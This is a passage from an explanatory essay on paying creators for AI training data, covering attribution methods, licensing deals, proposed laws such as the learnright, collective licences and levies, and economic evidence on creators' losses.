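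Owners can also cheat by copying their data. In the example where A and B are interchangeable, each is due 3. If B opens a second account with the same pictures, the accounts count as three interchangeable owners, each due 2, so B collects 4 and A gets 2. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it open.

### What data attribution can estimate

Data attribution estimates how much each training work contributed to a model or to one of its outputs. The methods that need the least computation look for training works that resemble the output. Balan, Gilbert and Collomosse object in *Content ARCs* that correlation isn't causation. If a user asks for a watercolour fox, the closest match may be one illustrator's fox, even if the model learned foxes from wildlife photographs and watercolour from landscapes. A drawing the developer never used could match just as well.

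Influence functions, a more ambitious approach, estimate how the output would change if one work had counted slightly more in training. An exact calculation involves inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight in the model, so researchers use approximations. Chaimanowong notes that it is still controversial whether the results reflect a work's real importance in large models. Another method, ProMark, adds an invisible watermark to each owner's pictures before training and looks for traces of it in the output. This tests for cause more directly, but it can't be used on models that have already been trained. Balan and colleagues say that neither ProMark nor Shapley values can handle billions of works.

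The best check on any of these methods is to retrain the model without certain works and see what changes. Researchers have done this mostly with small models and small collections, and the results have been mixed and sometimes strange. Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that, for image generators, versions of one method with no theoretical justification beat the theoretically justified versions. The effect of removing a single drawing from a large general model's training data would probably be too small to distinguish from the random differences between training runs.

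Several companies sell estimates of how much of a generated track comes from particular recordings or catalogues. Two of them, Musical AI and Sureel, have agreements with Symphonic. STIM, the Swedish songwriters' society, chose Sureel's software for an AI licence launched in 2025. Sonilo also promises reports that identify the rightsholders to pay. These estimates are most believable for a model trained on a known, licensed collection made up of a few large catalogues, and least believable for one song among millions.

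There is no agreed independent test of these companies' percentages. Musicians can't run their own because only the developer has the model and the training data. Rough estimates may still be good enough for dividing a pool if everyone accepts them, much as songwriters' societies have long estimated radio play from samples. But a figure such as 0.03% is better understood as a rule for dividing money than as a measurement.

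### Why the biggest owners get deals first

Negotiating a licence for one drawing costs about as much as negotiating one for a million articles, so AI companies start with owners who can license many works in one contract. Those owners also know which rights they hold, whereas an illustrator may need permission from several clients before she can license her portfolio.

Large owners can also afford to sue. Tobitt reports that Folha, a Brazilian newspaper, settled its lawsuit against OpenAI by signing an agreement, and Warner's deals with the music generators also came out of lawsuits. An AI company has little to fear from one illustrator, especially if she never registered her drawings. But size doesn't guarantee a deal. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster sued OpenAI after it turned down their offer of a licence in 2024.

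Some people see this pattern as a reason not to require licences. The US Justice Department argues, in a brief supporting OpenAI in the *New York Times* lawsuit and quoted on Techdirt's *fair use* page, that fees would go disproportionately to old media companies because they have published so much, and that only the largest technology companies might be able to pay. Both worries are reasonable, but the voluntary market already favours large publishers, so leaving it alone wouldn't help small ones. The concern about who could pay applies more to flat fees than to a fee like Yahoo's, which rises with revenue.

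### "If it's legal to just use it, why pay?"

Lawyers and commentators have turned Jack Conte's question into arguments that matter more in court. Tech companies have said that they couldn't possibly license everything they need. Stratton (2025) replies in *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees* that their own behaviour suggests otherwise, and Tech Policy Press makes the same case by listing OpenAI's deals with the Financial Times, Reuters, Hearst and others. ProMarket adds that no licensing market existed when the first lawsuits began in 2022, so each deal since has weakened the companies' fair use defence. Copyright Alliance's *AI Copyright Licensing* argues that the judges in the Anthropic and Meta cases were wrong to ignore the market that has developed since 2022.

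The companies' best reply is that a payment can buy something other than permission to copy.

A licence fee can buy access to paywalled archives, clean files and live feeds, which are worth money whether or not the law requires a licence for training. For years Anthropic relied on fair use and paid no news publisher. Its first deal with a news publisher, the Associated Press, was connected with election night, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*. A company can't get quick, reliable election results from an old copy of the web. Speed matters in other deals too, because a licence may settle in a week what would take three years to settle in court.

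A company may also pay to avoid the risk of losing in court. Suppose it is 90% sure it would win a case but would owe $500 million if it lost. Its expected loss is $50 million, so any settlement below that is a good bargain. American courts generally refuse to treat a settlement as evidence that the claim was valid, because doing so would discourage people from settling.

These replies fit the AP and Warner agreements well but the HarperCollins deal less well, because Microsoft was paying for the right to train on books that anyone could buy in a shop. Microsoft may have wanted certainty there too, but the deal can still fairly be described as a market, since a buyer paid a public price that a publisher and some authors accepted.

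Conte's argument is less helpful to the illustrators and musicians he was speaking for, because a deal with News Corp doesn't show that anyone buys licences for work like theirs. Agreements like Symphonic's are better evidence of a market for small creators' work, because they cover training and are open to little-known musicians. The evidence would be stronger if those musicians' earnings were published.

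## What new laws would make AI companies pay creators?

Voluntary licences and current copyright law do little for creators without a publisher, label or big archive behind them. Legal scholars, campaigners and one AI developer have proposed new laws to change this. Most proposals follow one of four designs: a new exclusive right over machine learning, a collective licence that covers people who never joined, a levy, or compensation for proven losses. The collective licence comes in two versions.

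| Design | Who may refuse | Who pays | What triggers payment | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learnright | Anyone who has registered the work | Developers | Training on a registered work | The owner of the right, usually through a broker |
| Extended collective licence | Anyone, by opting out | Developers who take the licence | Training under the licence | A collecting society, for members and non-members |
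| Compulsory licence (India's version) | Nobody | Developers | Earning money from the model | A central collecting body, for rightsholders |
| Levy (Open Future's version) | Nobody, unless the work is behind a paywall or similar barrier | Companies that sell access to models in the EU | The sale | Creators and rightsholders, plus libraries, museums and similar bodies |
| Lost-profits rule | Nobody | The AI provider | A proven loss above a threshold | The creator who proves it |

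Only the learnright or the extended licence would let an illustrator show her portfolio to everyone and still refuse to have AI trained on it.

### The learnright

Copyright stops people from copying a book but has never stopped anyone from learning from it. In *Copyright Law Wasn’t Built for the AI Era. We Need ‘Learnright.'* (2026), Malone, a management professor at MIT, and Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, argue that this arrangement depended on the limits of human learners. American copyright gives an author six exclusive rights, including the rights to copy a work, distribute it and perform it in public. Malone and Pasquale propose adding a seventh, the right to decide whether an AI system may learn from the work.

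Under Malone and Pasquale's proposal, a developer would need a licence before training. Creators would choose brokers to negotiate for them, or a clearing house could do so, much as the songwriters' society ASCAP collects fees from radio stations and venues. Supply and demand would set the price. Auditors would check what data went into a model but wouldn't trace outputs back to particular works, so the scheme avoids the unreliable attribution methods that some payment plans need. The proposal also includes rewards for employees who report unlicensed training, and penalties well above the unpaid fee.

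Creators would have to register their work to get this protection. Malone and Pasquale count that as an advantage, because it would keep out material whose makers didn't think it worth registering. Developers could keep using billions of forum posts for free and pay only for registered work. But a registration requirement excluded many self-published and foreign writers from the Anthropic settlement, and it would probably exclude many of the same people here. It may also conflict with the Berne Convention, which nearly every country has joined and which forbids members to make foreign authors' copyright depend on formalities such as registration. If the learnright is part of copyright, foreign authors might have to get it automatically, and the registration requirement would apply only to Americans.

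The learnright would give an illustrator a new right to decide whether developers can train on her pictures, even if a court would consider the training fair use. She wouldn't own her style, though, so a developer who wanted a model to draw like her could still pay another artist to paint fifty pictures in that style and train on those.

A creator could charge a lot to someone making an AI clone of her, but to get much from a company building a general model, she would need a broker who represented many creators.

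In *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025) distinguish their plan from other scholars' proposals to accept unlicensed training in return for a levy or a compulsory fee. Their plan preserves the owner's right to refuse, which makes it risky to people who think copyright already reaches too far. In *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, McSherry and Noble (2026) warn against new copyright rules for AI and against seeing the current lawsuits as a David-and-Goliath fight. The foundation also opposes the NO FAKES Act.

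One good reason for caution is that much ordinary software learns from text, including spam filters, search engines, translation tools and the programs a linguist might use to study ten thousand novels. Congress would need a definition that covered OpenAI but not the linguist, and companies would dispute its limits as soon as it passed.

### Licences that cover people who never joined

A collecting society sells licences covering the work of many creators, monitors use and shares out the money under fixed rules. Without such societies, every use of a song or article would need its own negotiation, as Copyright Clearance Center's *Collective Management Bridging Copyright History and the AI Future* (2026) explains. The Center sells such licences itself, so it is an interested party. A voluntary society can license only its members' work, though, and most people whose words and pictures are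 on the web don't belong to one.

Lawmakers could fill that gap with an extended collective licence or a compulsory licence. Nordic countries developed the first for broadcasting in the 1960s. It lets a society that represents enough creators of a given kind license the work of all of them, and creators who aren't members can claim a share or opt out. A compulsory licence has no opt-out. The United States has had one for songs since 1909. Once a song is out on a record, anyone may release a cover version by paying a fee that a government panel sets, now about 13 cents for each copy sold.

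One argument for imposing such a licence on AI training is that it would protect competition among AI companies. If data is available only through private deals, only a few large corporations will be able to afford it, according to ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025), so a statutory or collective system with standard terms would keep smaller developers in business. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* cites a British Film Institute count of more than 79 private deals between March 2023 and February 2025, and notes that only companies with plenty of capital can make them.

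It is less clear whether anybody could run a collective licence for training data. Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, examined this question in a 2026 paper in the journal *PNAS*. Her keynote talk the previous November, *Generative AI* (Samuelson, 2025), compared generative AI with photocopying, home taping, the internet and mass digitization, and considered collective licensing as a possible compromise.

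Paying the people whose work trains AI would be difficult because many of them are hard to find. A clearing house for photocopies could succeed because offices mostly copied journals and magazines, which a manageable number of publishers owned, but nobody has a list of the people who wrote the web. Music royalties are also easier to distribute because a song has a registered writer and a record of broadcasts, whereas the only contact for a recipe blog from 2011 may be an abandoned email address. The International Center for Law & Economics told the British government that licensing work by work could take thousands or even millions of transactions. A central body would cut the number of contracts, but it would still have to find the people it owed. If it couldn't, the money would sit undistributed or go to the members it already knew.

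Spain tried the extended version. Its culture ministry drafted a scheme for AI training in late 2024 and withdrew it early in 2025, after many creators objected. The second part of the article from Wolters Kluwer describes several faults in plans like this one:

- EU law already lets companies mine work for free unless the owner has reserved it, and a national licence can't override that. The Spanish licence could therefore have covered only work whose owner had already objected. A photographer who wanted to refuse altogether would have had to opt out twice, once from the free exception and once from the paid licence.
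- Developers had to "cease using" a work within ten working days of an opt-out. The draft didn't explain how to do that with a model already on the market, when removing one person's contribution may mean training the model again.
- A developer who had already licensed some of the same works directly might have had to pay twice.

The U.S. Copyright Office looked at these options in 2025 and preferred to let the voluntary market develop. It would consider extended licences only for particular kinds of work where that market failed. Separating the cases is sensible because, as the Office points out, licensing enough music for a program that makes simple jingles is much easier than licensing enough text for a leading language model.

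In December 2025 an Indian government committee went further, proposing a compulsory scheme. AI developers could train on any copyrighted work they can lawfully get, and owners could not refuse. Developers would owe a share of their revenue once they made money from the model. A government-appointed body would set the rate, and one central organisation would collect the money and distribute it through societies for each kind of work. *A hybrid path* (Narula, 2026), a law firm's sponsored article, considers whether a scheme like this could reconcile innovation with creators' interests. The committee promised a second paper within two months, but it had not appeared by October 2026, according to *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

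The Delhi High Court has given its first ruling in the news agency ANI's suit against OpenAI. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) calls it a narrow escape for the company. Justice Amit Bansal thought an injunction would hurt Indian AI development and millions of ChatGPT users. According to Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, the judge disagreed with the government's paper and held that building language models would become economically unviable if training needed licences from multiple sources. That is a strong objection to separate negotiations but a weaker one to a single licence from one body, where the cost depends almost entirely on the rate.

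### A levy

A levy drops permission altogether. The law lets companies train and charges them for the business that results.

Martin Senftleben, a law professor in Amsterdam, is one of the main academic advocates of charging for the supply of generative AI that can stand in for human work, instead of for training. In *Win-Win* (2025), he argues that the EU's AI Act and copyright rules obstruct AI training without ensuring that authors get paid.

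With that change, a country can tax what a company sells to its residents even if the company trained its model on another continent, so the location of training, which defeated Getty's main claim in London, no longer matters. Nobody has to prove that a particular drawing was in the training data before money comes in, although somebody still has to decide how to divide it.

In 2026 the French AI developer Mistral called for a European content levy. It has reasons to support one, because it already faces European copyright rules about reserved work and a levy on everyone who sells in Europe would also fall on its American rivals.

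The most detailed proposal so far is *Sharing the Value of AI training*, published on 10 November 2026 by Open Future, a European think tank. It would require any company that commercially supplies access to a model trained on publicly available content, wherever the company is based, to pay a percentage of its EU revenue from that access into one European fund. In return, creators would lose the right to opt their publicly available work out of training.

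Research would be exempt. Developing a model and releasing it under an open-source licence would also be exempt until somebody sold access to it. Material behind a paywall or another access control would be outside the scheme, and its owner could still license it separately. The levy also wouldn't apply to systems that fetch pages to answer a question, so news publishers could keep negotiating deals for that use.

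Most of the fund would go to creators and rightsholders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A fixed share would go to libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters, because they look after much of the material that models learn from. Open Future does not specify the size of any share or where to draw the line between open and commercial models.

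A levy on model access also leaves open how to count use when no one buys access. A company might build its model into a search engine or a phone and give the feature away, and the law would have to set a value on that access. In 1992 the United States put a small levy on digital audio recorders and blank digital media. It raised very little, partly because an appeals court ruled in 1999 that it didn't cover an early MP3 player that loaded songs from a computer, and people were moving their music to computers. A model-access levy could also raise little if companies stopped selling access and started selling finished work.

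Creators give up a lot in this exchange, since an illustrator could avoid training only by hiding her pictures, which would also hide them from clients. Some advocates for rightsholders reject levies, opt-outs and compulsory licences alike. They argue that one training run may use up a work's whole value, so the owner should set the price. This argument is strongest for a specialised archive that a model can learn from and then replace. The right to train on a single picture among billions wouldn't have sold for much anyway.

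### What 1% would pay

OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in November 2026, according to press reports. A 1% levy on that revenue would raise $500 million a year, or $50 each if it were divided equally among 10 million creators.

The other AI companies would also pay, and if that made the fund five times as large, each creator would get $250. But a European levy would apply only to European revenue, and some of the money would not reach individuals. If libraries and museums took 20% of the original $500 million and administration took 10% of the rest, each creator would get $36 instead of $50.

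The number of recipients affects each payment as much as the levy's rate does. A $500 million fund would pay $1,000 a year to each of 500,000 working professionals, a useful sum for an illustrator, but only 50 cents each to a billion people who have posted something online. The people who write the rules therefore have to decide whether a hobbyist with 40 drawings on a public site counts as a creator, and either answer will seem unfair to somebody. No plausible rate would provide a living for everyone. Paying 10 million people $10,000 a year would take $100 billion, twice OpenAI's revenue.

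Companies would also try to pass the charge on to users. *The economics of copyright and AI* (2025), a study for the European Parliament, found that a statutory licence was the best of the policies it compared, with users bearing most of the cost. At a 1% rate, someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot would pay only $2.40 more a year.

### Free training, then compensation

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, proposes letting AI companies train on any work and requiring them to pay only creators who lose money because of the AI. He set out the idea in "Permission to Learn", an essay in the *Network Law Review* in October 2026, and earlier on his business school's website. A creator could recover her lost profits, which Gans defines in *How should we deal with copyright and AI?* as the profits she would have made if the AI did not exist, minus her current profits.

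Several of Gans's books were in Books3. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Involuntary Credit*, Gans writes that he cannot tell from this what the books contributed to a model or whether a model cost him a sale.

Gans thinks ordinary copyright, rather than free training, is right for small models trained on a limited body of work, because the company can identify the owners and bargain with them. Ordinary copyright would presumably also apply to a clone fine-tuned on one illustrator's pictures. The lost-profits rule is for large models, where each work has little value on its own and nobody can tell in advance whose income will suffer.

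Suppose an illustrator would have earned $60,000 this year without AI but earns $45,000, and the law sets the threshold at $10,000 (Gans hasn't proposed a figure). She could recover the whole $15,000, because in the formal model behind the proposal, the provider must fully compensate any loss that exceeds the threshold. A colleague who lost $9,000 would get nothing. The rule is appealing because it ties payment to the loss of income many creators fear, whereas a levy pays an illustrator who has lost her clients on the same terms as one who is busier than ever.

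Someone has to calculate the $60,000, however. Brinsa asks readers to imagine a novelist whose income has fallen and who suspects that AI is the reason. She needs an expert to show what she would have earned without AI, but she has less money to pay one. The defendant could argue that her publisher cut its marketing, that readers moved to audiobooks, or that her last novel wasn't as good. If her former readers use several AI services, each company can also blame the others. An economist's report for a lawsuit can easily cost $50,000, so it wouldn't make sense for a novelist who lost $8,000 to commission one, even if she were certain to win.

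Gans concedes that smaller creators may struggle to get what they are owed, but argues that identifying and compensating the worst cases would still be worthwhile. That might work for a news publisher with detailed traffic records, but it would be much less useful to people whose losses are real but modest. They would also lose statutory damages for training copies, which Gans would abolish. The threat of those damages led Anthropic to settle with authors.

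Lawmakers could make claims cheaper by letting a union or society bring one case for all the illustrators in a country, based on their average earnings before and after image generators arrived. Courts could presume that AI caused any unusual fall in earnings unless the company showed otherwise. But each illustrator would then receive an average payment from a common fund, so the scheme would amount to a levy with higher legal costs.

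Brinsa also worries about the timing. Gans filed a brief supporting fair use in the case that the *New York Times* and the Authors Guild brought against OpenAI. A court can rule that training is fair use, but only Congress can create the right to compensation. If the court ruled that way and Congress didn't act, creators would lose their claims over training and get nothing in return. Gans doesn't want this result, since he argues for payment, but creators would be unwise to accept a fair use ruling on a promise of compensation later.

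### Whether authors would see the money

Under any of these laws, most of the money could go to publishers, record labels and film studios, as it often does under voluntary licences. An American artists' trade body warned in November 2025 that artists without creative control over AI deals could end up with "scraps", as Woodbridge and O'Hare note.

*AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes at length an October 2026 paper on this subject by Elena Izyumenko, who teaches intellectual property law at the university's Institute for Information Law. Izyumenko agrees that creators should share in the value that AI companies build on their work. But she objects to politicians and lobbyists invoking creators' human rights to justify stronger copyright, which may mainly enrich whoever has bought the copyrights.

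Her argument rests on the difference between a property right and an author's right. European law protects intellectual property as property, which a record label can own. The UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights instead protects a person's moral and material interests in work "of which [she or] he is the author". The UN committee that interprets the covenant has said that this covers human beings, not corporations. So a government could double a record label's licensing income without doing anything for the human right it claimed to defend.

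One remedy is a right to payment that authors can't sign away. A publisher could still buy the copyright in a novel, including the power to license it for training, but the novelist would keep a claim to a share of the payment. Open Future's levy includes a claim of this kind. *Elaborating a Human Rights Friendly Copyright Framework For Generative AI* (2024) also proposes one, under which companies could train without permission and human creators would hold the resulting right to payment.

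American musicians already have something similar. When a digital radio service plays a recording under the statutory licence, the law gives half the fee to the recording's owner (usually a label), 45% to the featured artist and 5% to session musicians and backing singers. The collecting body pays the featured artist directly, so the label can't keep the money to recover an advance. By contrast, HarperCollins's authors got their half of Microsoft's money only because the publisher chose to offer it.

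According to Rijo, Izyumenko finds a weakness in every remedy, including this payment right and a general AI levy for culture. The payment right has two clear weaknesses. First, the law can make the payment impossible to sign away, but it can't stop a publisher from lowering other payments. A novelist who could expect $500 a year from an AI fund might get a slightly smaller advance on her next book. Second, many creators aren't legally authors. In the United States, an employer counts as the author of what its staff make on the job, and so do some clients who commission work. A right for "authors" might therefore pay Disney for its animators' drawings unless the statute gave the right to the people who drew them.

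### Britain and the European Union

In Britain, 88% of responses to a government consultation favoured requiring a licence in every case. More than 1,000 musicians also released a silent album in protest at the government's plan to let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opts out. In March 2026 the government stopped treating the opt-out as its preferred policy, but it didn't adopt the licensing rule either.

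*Permission to Learn*, a report by the British think tank Onward (not Gans's essay of the same title), predicts that an opt-in rule would cripple AI development in Britain and warns that an opt-out has dangers too. A charge on sales would get more money to British illustrators than a stricter licensing rule, which OpenAI could satisfy by leaving its servers in Texas.

In a resolution on 10 March 2026, the European Parliament called widespread copyright violations by AI providers "a clear violation of creators' fundamental rights". Izyumenko's paper is partly a response to that language. The Parliament also opposed a global licence that would let companies train AI in exchange for a flat-rate payment. Unlike a flat-rate payment, Open Future's levy rises with revenue, but creators would still give up the power to refuse, so its supporters will have trouble persuading the same members.

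The European Commission has since asked for views on changing the copyright rules to improve creators' pay and make protected work easier for AI companies to get. Open Future thinks those aims conflict as long as the EU pursues them one transaction at a time, because tighter opt-outs block developers and broader exceptions leave creators unpaid. Only the Commission can propose an EU law, and it hadn't put one forward by early December 2026.

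## Would payment for training data protect creators' livelihoods?

A levy or a licence would send creators some money. Whether it would keep them in work depends on how much they are losing to AI and on how companies respond to having to pay. Economists have decent measurements of the losses in a few markets, but they mostly have mathematical models of the companies' response. In one of these models, creators lose their remaining sales when companies have to pay.

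### Measured losses

The clearest measurements concern stock pictures, the ready-made images that businesses and journalists license. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest sites that sell them. In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept AI-generated pictures if sellers labelled them, and it began doing so six months later. For legal reasons it kept AI pictures out of searches involving brand names. Goldberg and Lam compared the change in ordinary searches with the change in brand-name searches over the same months, which removes the effect of anything that affected the whole site, such as a bad year for advertising. Their sample covered 3.2 million pictures from 62,000 sellers, according to Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*.

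After AI pictures arrived, the number of new pictures made without AI fell by about 20%, and the number of people posting them fell by about 22%. Sales of pictures made without AI fell by about a third, while total sales rose by 39%.

The losses were uneven. AI pictures almost completely took over small, specialised subjects. Sellers lost less ground in pictures of people, possibly because the site requires a signed release from anyone whose likeness appears, which is harder to get for a generated face. The sellers who left tended to be the weaker ones, judging by the quality of the pictures that remained.

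These figures describe kinds of pictures more than they do people. A photographer who switched to AI counts as a loss on the non-AI side, even if she earns as much as before. Some sellers may also have moved into the brand-name searches, which would distort the comparison. However, Goldberg and Lam got similar results when they matched the groups in other ways.

Demand for commissioned work has fallen too. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu tracked about 1.4 million job posts on a large freelance site. In the eight months after ChatGPT came out, posts for writing and coding fell by 21% compared with posts for jobs that software couldn't do as easily. Image generators reduced posts for image work by 17%. Post counts don't measure any drop in pay from clients who still hire.

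The evidence on books is more mixed. Monthly e-book releases on Amazon rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) found that more than half of the 2025 releases contained AI text and that readers used those books less than others. Authors who were publishing before language models arrived now release more books in total and about as many without AI as before. An earlier version of the paper, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026), concluded that AI had not displaced these authors, though they could release as many books as before and still sell fewer copies of each.

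*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) examines daily Amazon sales of 14,419 self-published genre novels through June 2026. None of the books disclosed whether they contained AI text. Books in which detection software found more than 25% AI text made up a large share of the catalogue and a smaller share of sales, but still sold on a commercial scale. Judge Chhabria wanted roughly this kind of evidence in the Meta case, and the authors who sued hadn't supplied it. A plaintiff would still have to show that readers would otherwise have bought books by human authors.

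*The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2026) used two large US government surveys from 2017 to 2024 to compare artistic occupations that are more exposed to language models with those that are less exposed. Through 2023 it found almost no effect on earnings, while the evidence on employment was mixed. These results are only partly reassuring, because the data are old by AI standards, one of the surveys leaves out the self-employed, and exposure to language models is a poor guide to how image generators affect illustrators.

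The findings are compatible if AI mainly replaces work whose buyers don't care who made it, such as a picture of a handshake for a company, rather than work like a favourite author's next novel. Makridis (2026) argues in *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* that if audiences value human-made work, reliable proof of who made it becomes economically important.

### What creators fear

Surveys and interviews are gloomier, but they mostly record what creators expect. For *The Starving Artist vs. A.I*, the sociologists Petre and Ticona spent a year questioning authors, screenwriters, voice actors and visual artists, and they wonder whether paid creative work still has a place. In Adobe's survey, 69% of creators likewise said they worried about training on their work.

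Some surveys ask about actual losses. In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 26% of the illustrators who responded said they had already lost work to generative AI. That is closer to a measurement, but people who have lost work have more reason to respond, and illustrators often don't know why a client stopped hiring them.

The most quoted figure for musicians is a forecast from a 2024 study by CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies, which put 24% of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028. CISAC's members would collect many of the payments that such a forecast helps to justify.

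### How payment could cost a creator her sales

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a site that, like Shutterstock and Adobe Stock, sells creators' pictures alongside pictures from an AI trained on them.

The model has two creators, one better than the other. Buyers' tastes are spread evenly along a line, with one creator's style at each end. A buyer's gain from a creator's picture is its quality, minus its price, minus the distance between the buyer's taste and that creator's style. The AI can match any buyer's taste exactly, so distance doesn't matter for AI pictures. If both creators supply training data, the quality of AI pictures is a base level plus half of each creator's quality.

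The site sets one price for all creators' pictures and another for AI pictures. Each creator has costs, and if she can't cover them, she leaves and takes her training data with her.

Luo and colleagues compare two sets of rules.

- **Without payment**, anyone who sells on the site has to let the AI train on her work, and she earns only from her own sales. The site keeps all the AI revenue, so it would like to steer buyers towards the AI. But if the weaker creator sells too little, she leaves and the AI gets worse. The site therefore keeps creators' pictures cheap enough for her to go on selling some.
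- **With payment**, creators may refuse training, and those who agree split a share of the AI revenue equally. The weaker creator can now cover her costs without selling anything. The site no longer needs to protect her sales, so it raises the price of creators' pictures and her buyers go to the AI.

An illustration with made-up numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose the weaker creator's quality is 0.5 and the stronger one's is 0.8. The AI's base quality is 0.05, so training on both brings it to 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.70. Creators receive half the revenue from their own sales and, under the payment rules, half the AI revenue to split. Staying on the site costs each creator 0.04 times her quality, which is 0.02 for the weaker one. The paper's equations then give these results, in arbitrary units of money:

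| | Before the AI | AI, no payment | AI, with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' pictures | 0.325 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Price of AI pictures | none | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Buyers who choose the weaker creator | 17.5% | 10% | 0% |
| Buyers who choose the stronger creator | 47.5% | 40% | 5% |
| Buyers who choose the AI | none | 50% | 95% |
| Buyers who choose nothing | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Weaker creator's net income | 0.008 | 0 | 0.146 |
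| Stronger creator's net income | 0.045 | 0.048 | 0.153 |
| Site's profit | 0.106 | 0.450 | 0.351 |
| Buyers' gain after paying | 0.128 | 0.085 | 0.001 |

In the middle column, the weaker creator sells to 10% of buyers at 0.40 and keeps half the revenue. Her share is 0.02, which exactly covers her costs. If the site raised the price to 0.41, she would make about 0.018 and leave. In the last column, she gets a quarter of all AI revenue, about 0.166, and has 0.146 left after costs.

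Under the payment rules, the site stops keeping creators' pictures affordable, while the AI is no better or cheaper than before. Buyers lose nearly all their previous gains because the site charges them the full amount an AI picture is worth to them. The site's profit falls by about a fifth, so in this example it would pay creators only if the law required it.

Payment leaves both creators with much more money than before, but it leaves the weaker one with no customers and the stronger one with almost none. It therefore protects their livelihoods very well if a livelihood means income, but not if it means having customers.

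A better AI makes the difference larger. If the base quality in the example rises to 0.15, the trained AI equals the stronger creator, and under the payment rules it takes the whole market. Both creators then earn income only from their data. Without payment, a better AI sells at a higher price, while the price and sales of creators' pictures stay the same.

### Which assumptions matter

The result depends on the site needing every creator's data. Luo and colleagues assume that the AI can't make money without the creators' work, since buyers can already use general AI elsewhere, and that a creator who leaves withdraws her data. They acknowledge that if the site held permanent rights to old pictures, it would have less reason to protect her sales even without payment. A real picture agency with hundreds of millions of images would also lose little if one photographer left, so it would have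 reason to protect photographers' sales only if many might leave together. Luo and colleagues therefore probably overstate how well unpaid creators are protected now, and so how much protection they would lose if they were paid.

There is also only one site, which sets the price of everyone's work, and a creator who leaves it earns nothing. That is fairly realistic for stock photography, where uniform prices are common. But no site can price an illustrator out of the market if she quotes her own fees and finds her own clients.

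The equal split has a narrower effect. If the site instead paid creators according to their contribution to the AI's quality, the weaker creator in the example would still sell nothing, and her net income would be about 0.108 instead of 0.146. If her pictures taught the AI very little, payment by contribution might not cover her costs, while equal sharing would pay her anyway. Half the AI revenue is also a generous share, and a smaller one would reduce her gain.

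The result holds up better when the AI is awkward to use. In the example, the weaker creator starts selling again only once the effort of getting the right picture from the AI is as much of a burden to a buyer as paying about 0.41, more than half the original price of an AI picture.

The worry that payment would speed up displacement is a reason to design schemes on picture sites like Shutterstock's carefully, but it is a weak objection to a levy on general models trained on the open web. OpenAI doesn't sell the illustrator's pictures or set her prices, and it would lose almost nothing if she took her portfolio down. It has no reason to protect her sales today, so a levy couldn't take that protection away.

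Payments from a levy on general models would be small compared with creators' losses. A photographer who earned $1,000 a year from 2,000 stock pictures and lost a third of it, in line with the fall that Goldberg and Lam measured, would be down about $330. By rough estimate, Shutterstock's fund would pay her $100 a year for that many pictures, and an equal share of a 1% levy on OpenAI would be $50. Together, these would replace less than half her loss. They would replace a far smaller share of an illustrator's $15,000 loss in commissions.

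### When copyright helps everyone, and when it may not

Joshua Gans arrived at his lost-profits rule, one of the proposals for new laws, by asking when copyright over training makes society as a whole better off, counting buyers and AI companies as well as creators. In *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2024), he concludes that the answer depends on whether creators and AI companies can bargain.

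In his model, a creator decides how much to invest in the quality of her work. An AI trained on it may let some customers reproduce the work without buying it, which lowers the price she can charge, so she invests less. With the paper's simplest cost formula, the quality she chooses is a quarter of the share of the work's value that buyers can't get from the AI. She chooses 0.25 if AI users can't reproduce the work at all, and 0.15 if they can reproduce it 40% of the time.

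For a small model, such as a chatbot that answers questions about one television series from its scripts, the developer knows whose work it needs and can negotiate. The two sides will strike whatever deal makes them best off together, whether or not the law protects the scripts. Copyright therefore gives the creator a better deal without stopping the developer from building the chatbot. Expecting this, she puts more into the work beforehand. Gans concludes that protection raises welfare in this case.

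Economists convened by the U.S. Copyright Office made the same distinction between what they called bounded and unbounded models. They expect efficient deals over bounded models without much new policy, as long as ownership is clear (Lutes, 2025, *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy*).

Gans assumes that a large model draws on too much work for anyone to negotiate over it. With strong copyright, the company then trains without protected work and builds a worse AI, while with no copyright the AI is better but creators invest less. Free training is the better rule when creative work as a whole makes the AI much cheaper to train and the expected harm to creators is small by comparison. Gans concentrates on this case in a later version of the paper, with many creators who can't know in advance which of them the AI will hurt.

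Gans's conclusion about large models is weaker because he wrote in 2024, when licensing deals were rare and their terms unknown. Pools such as the Internet Licensing Collective, which licenses thousands of publishers' sites together, also make his assumption about negotiation less safe now, at least for the better organised industries.

The other weakness, which matters more to creators, is that the model assumes demand for the AI affects demand for a creator's work only through leakage. Leakage means that people use the AI to get a particular work without paying for it. But the stock-picture sellers lost customers to new pictures that weren't copies of theirs. If the model included that kind of competition, the harm to creators from large AI models would be greater. Copyright wouldn't necessarily prevent this harm, though, because training on openly licensed work can cause it too.

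### Whether people stop sharing their work

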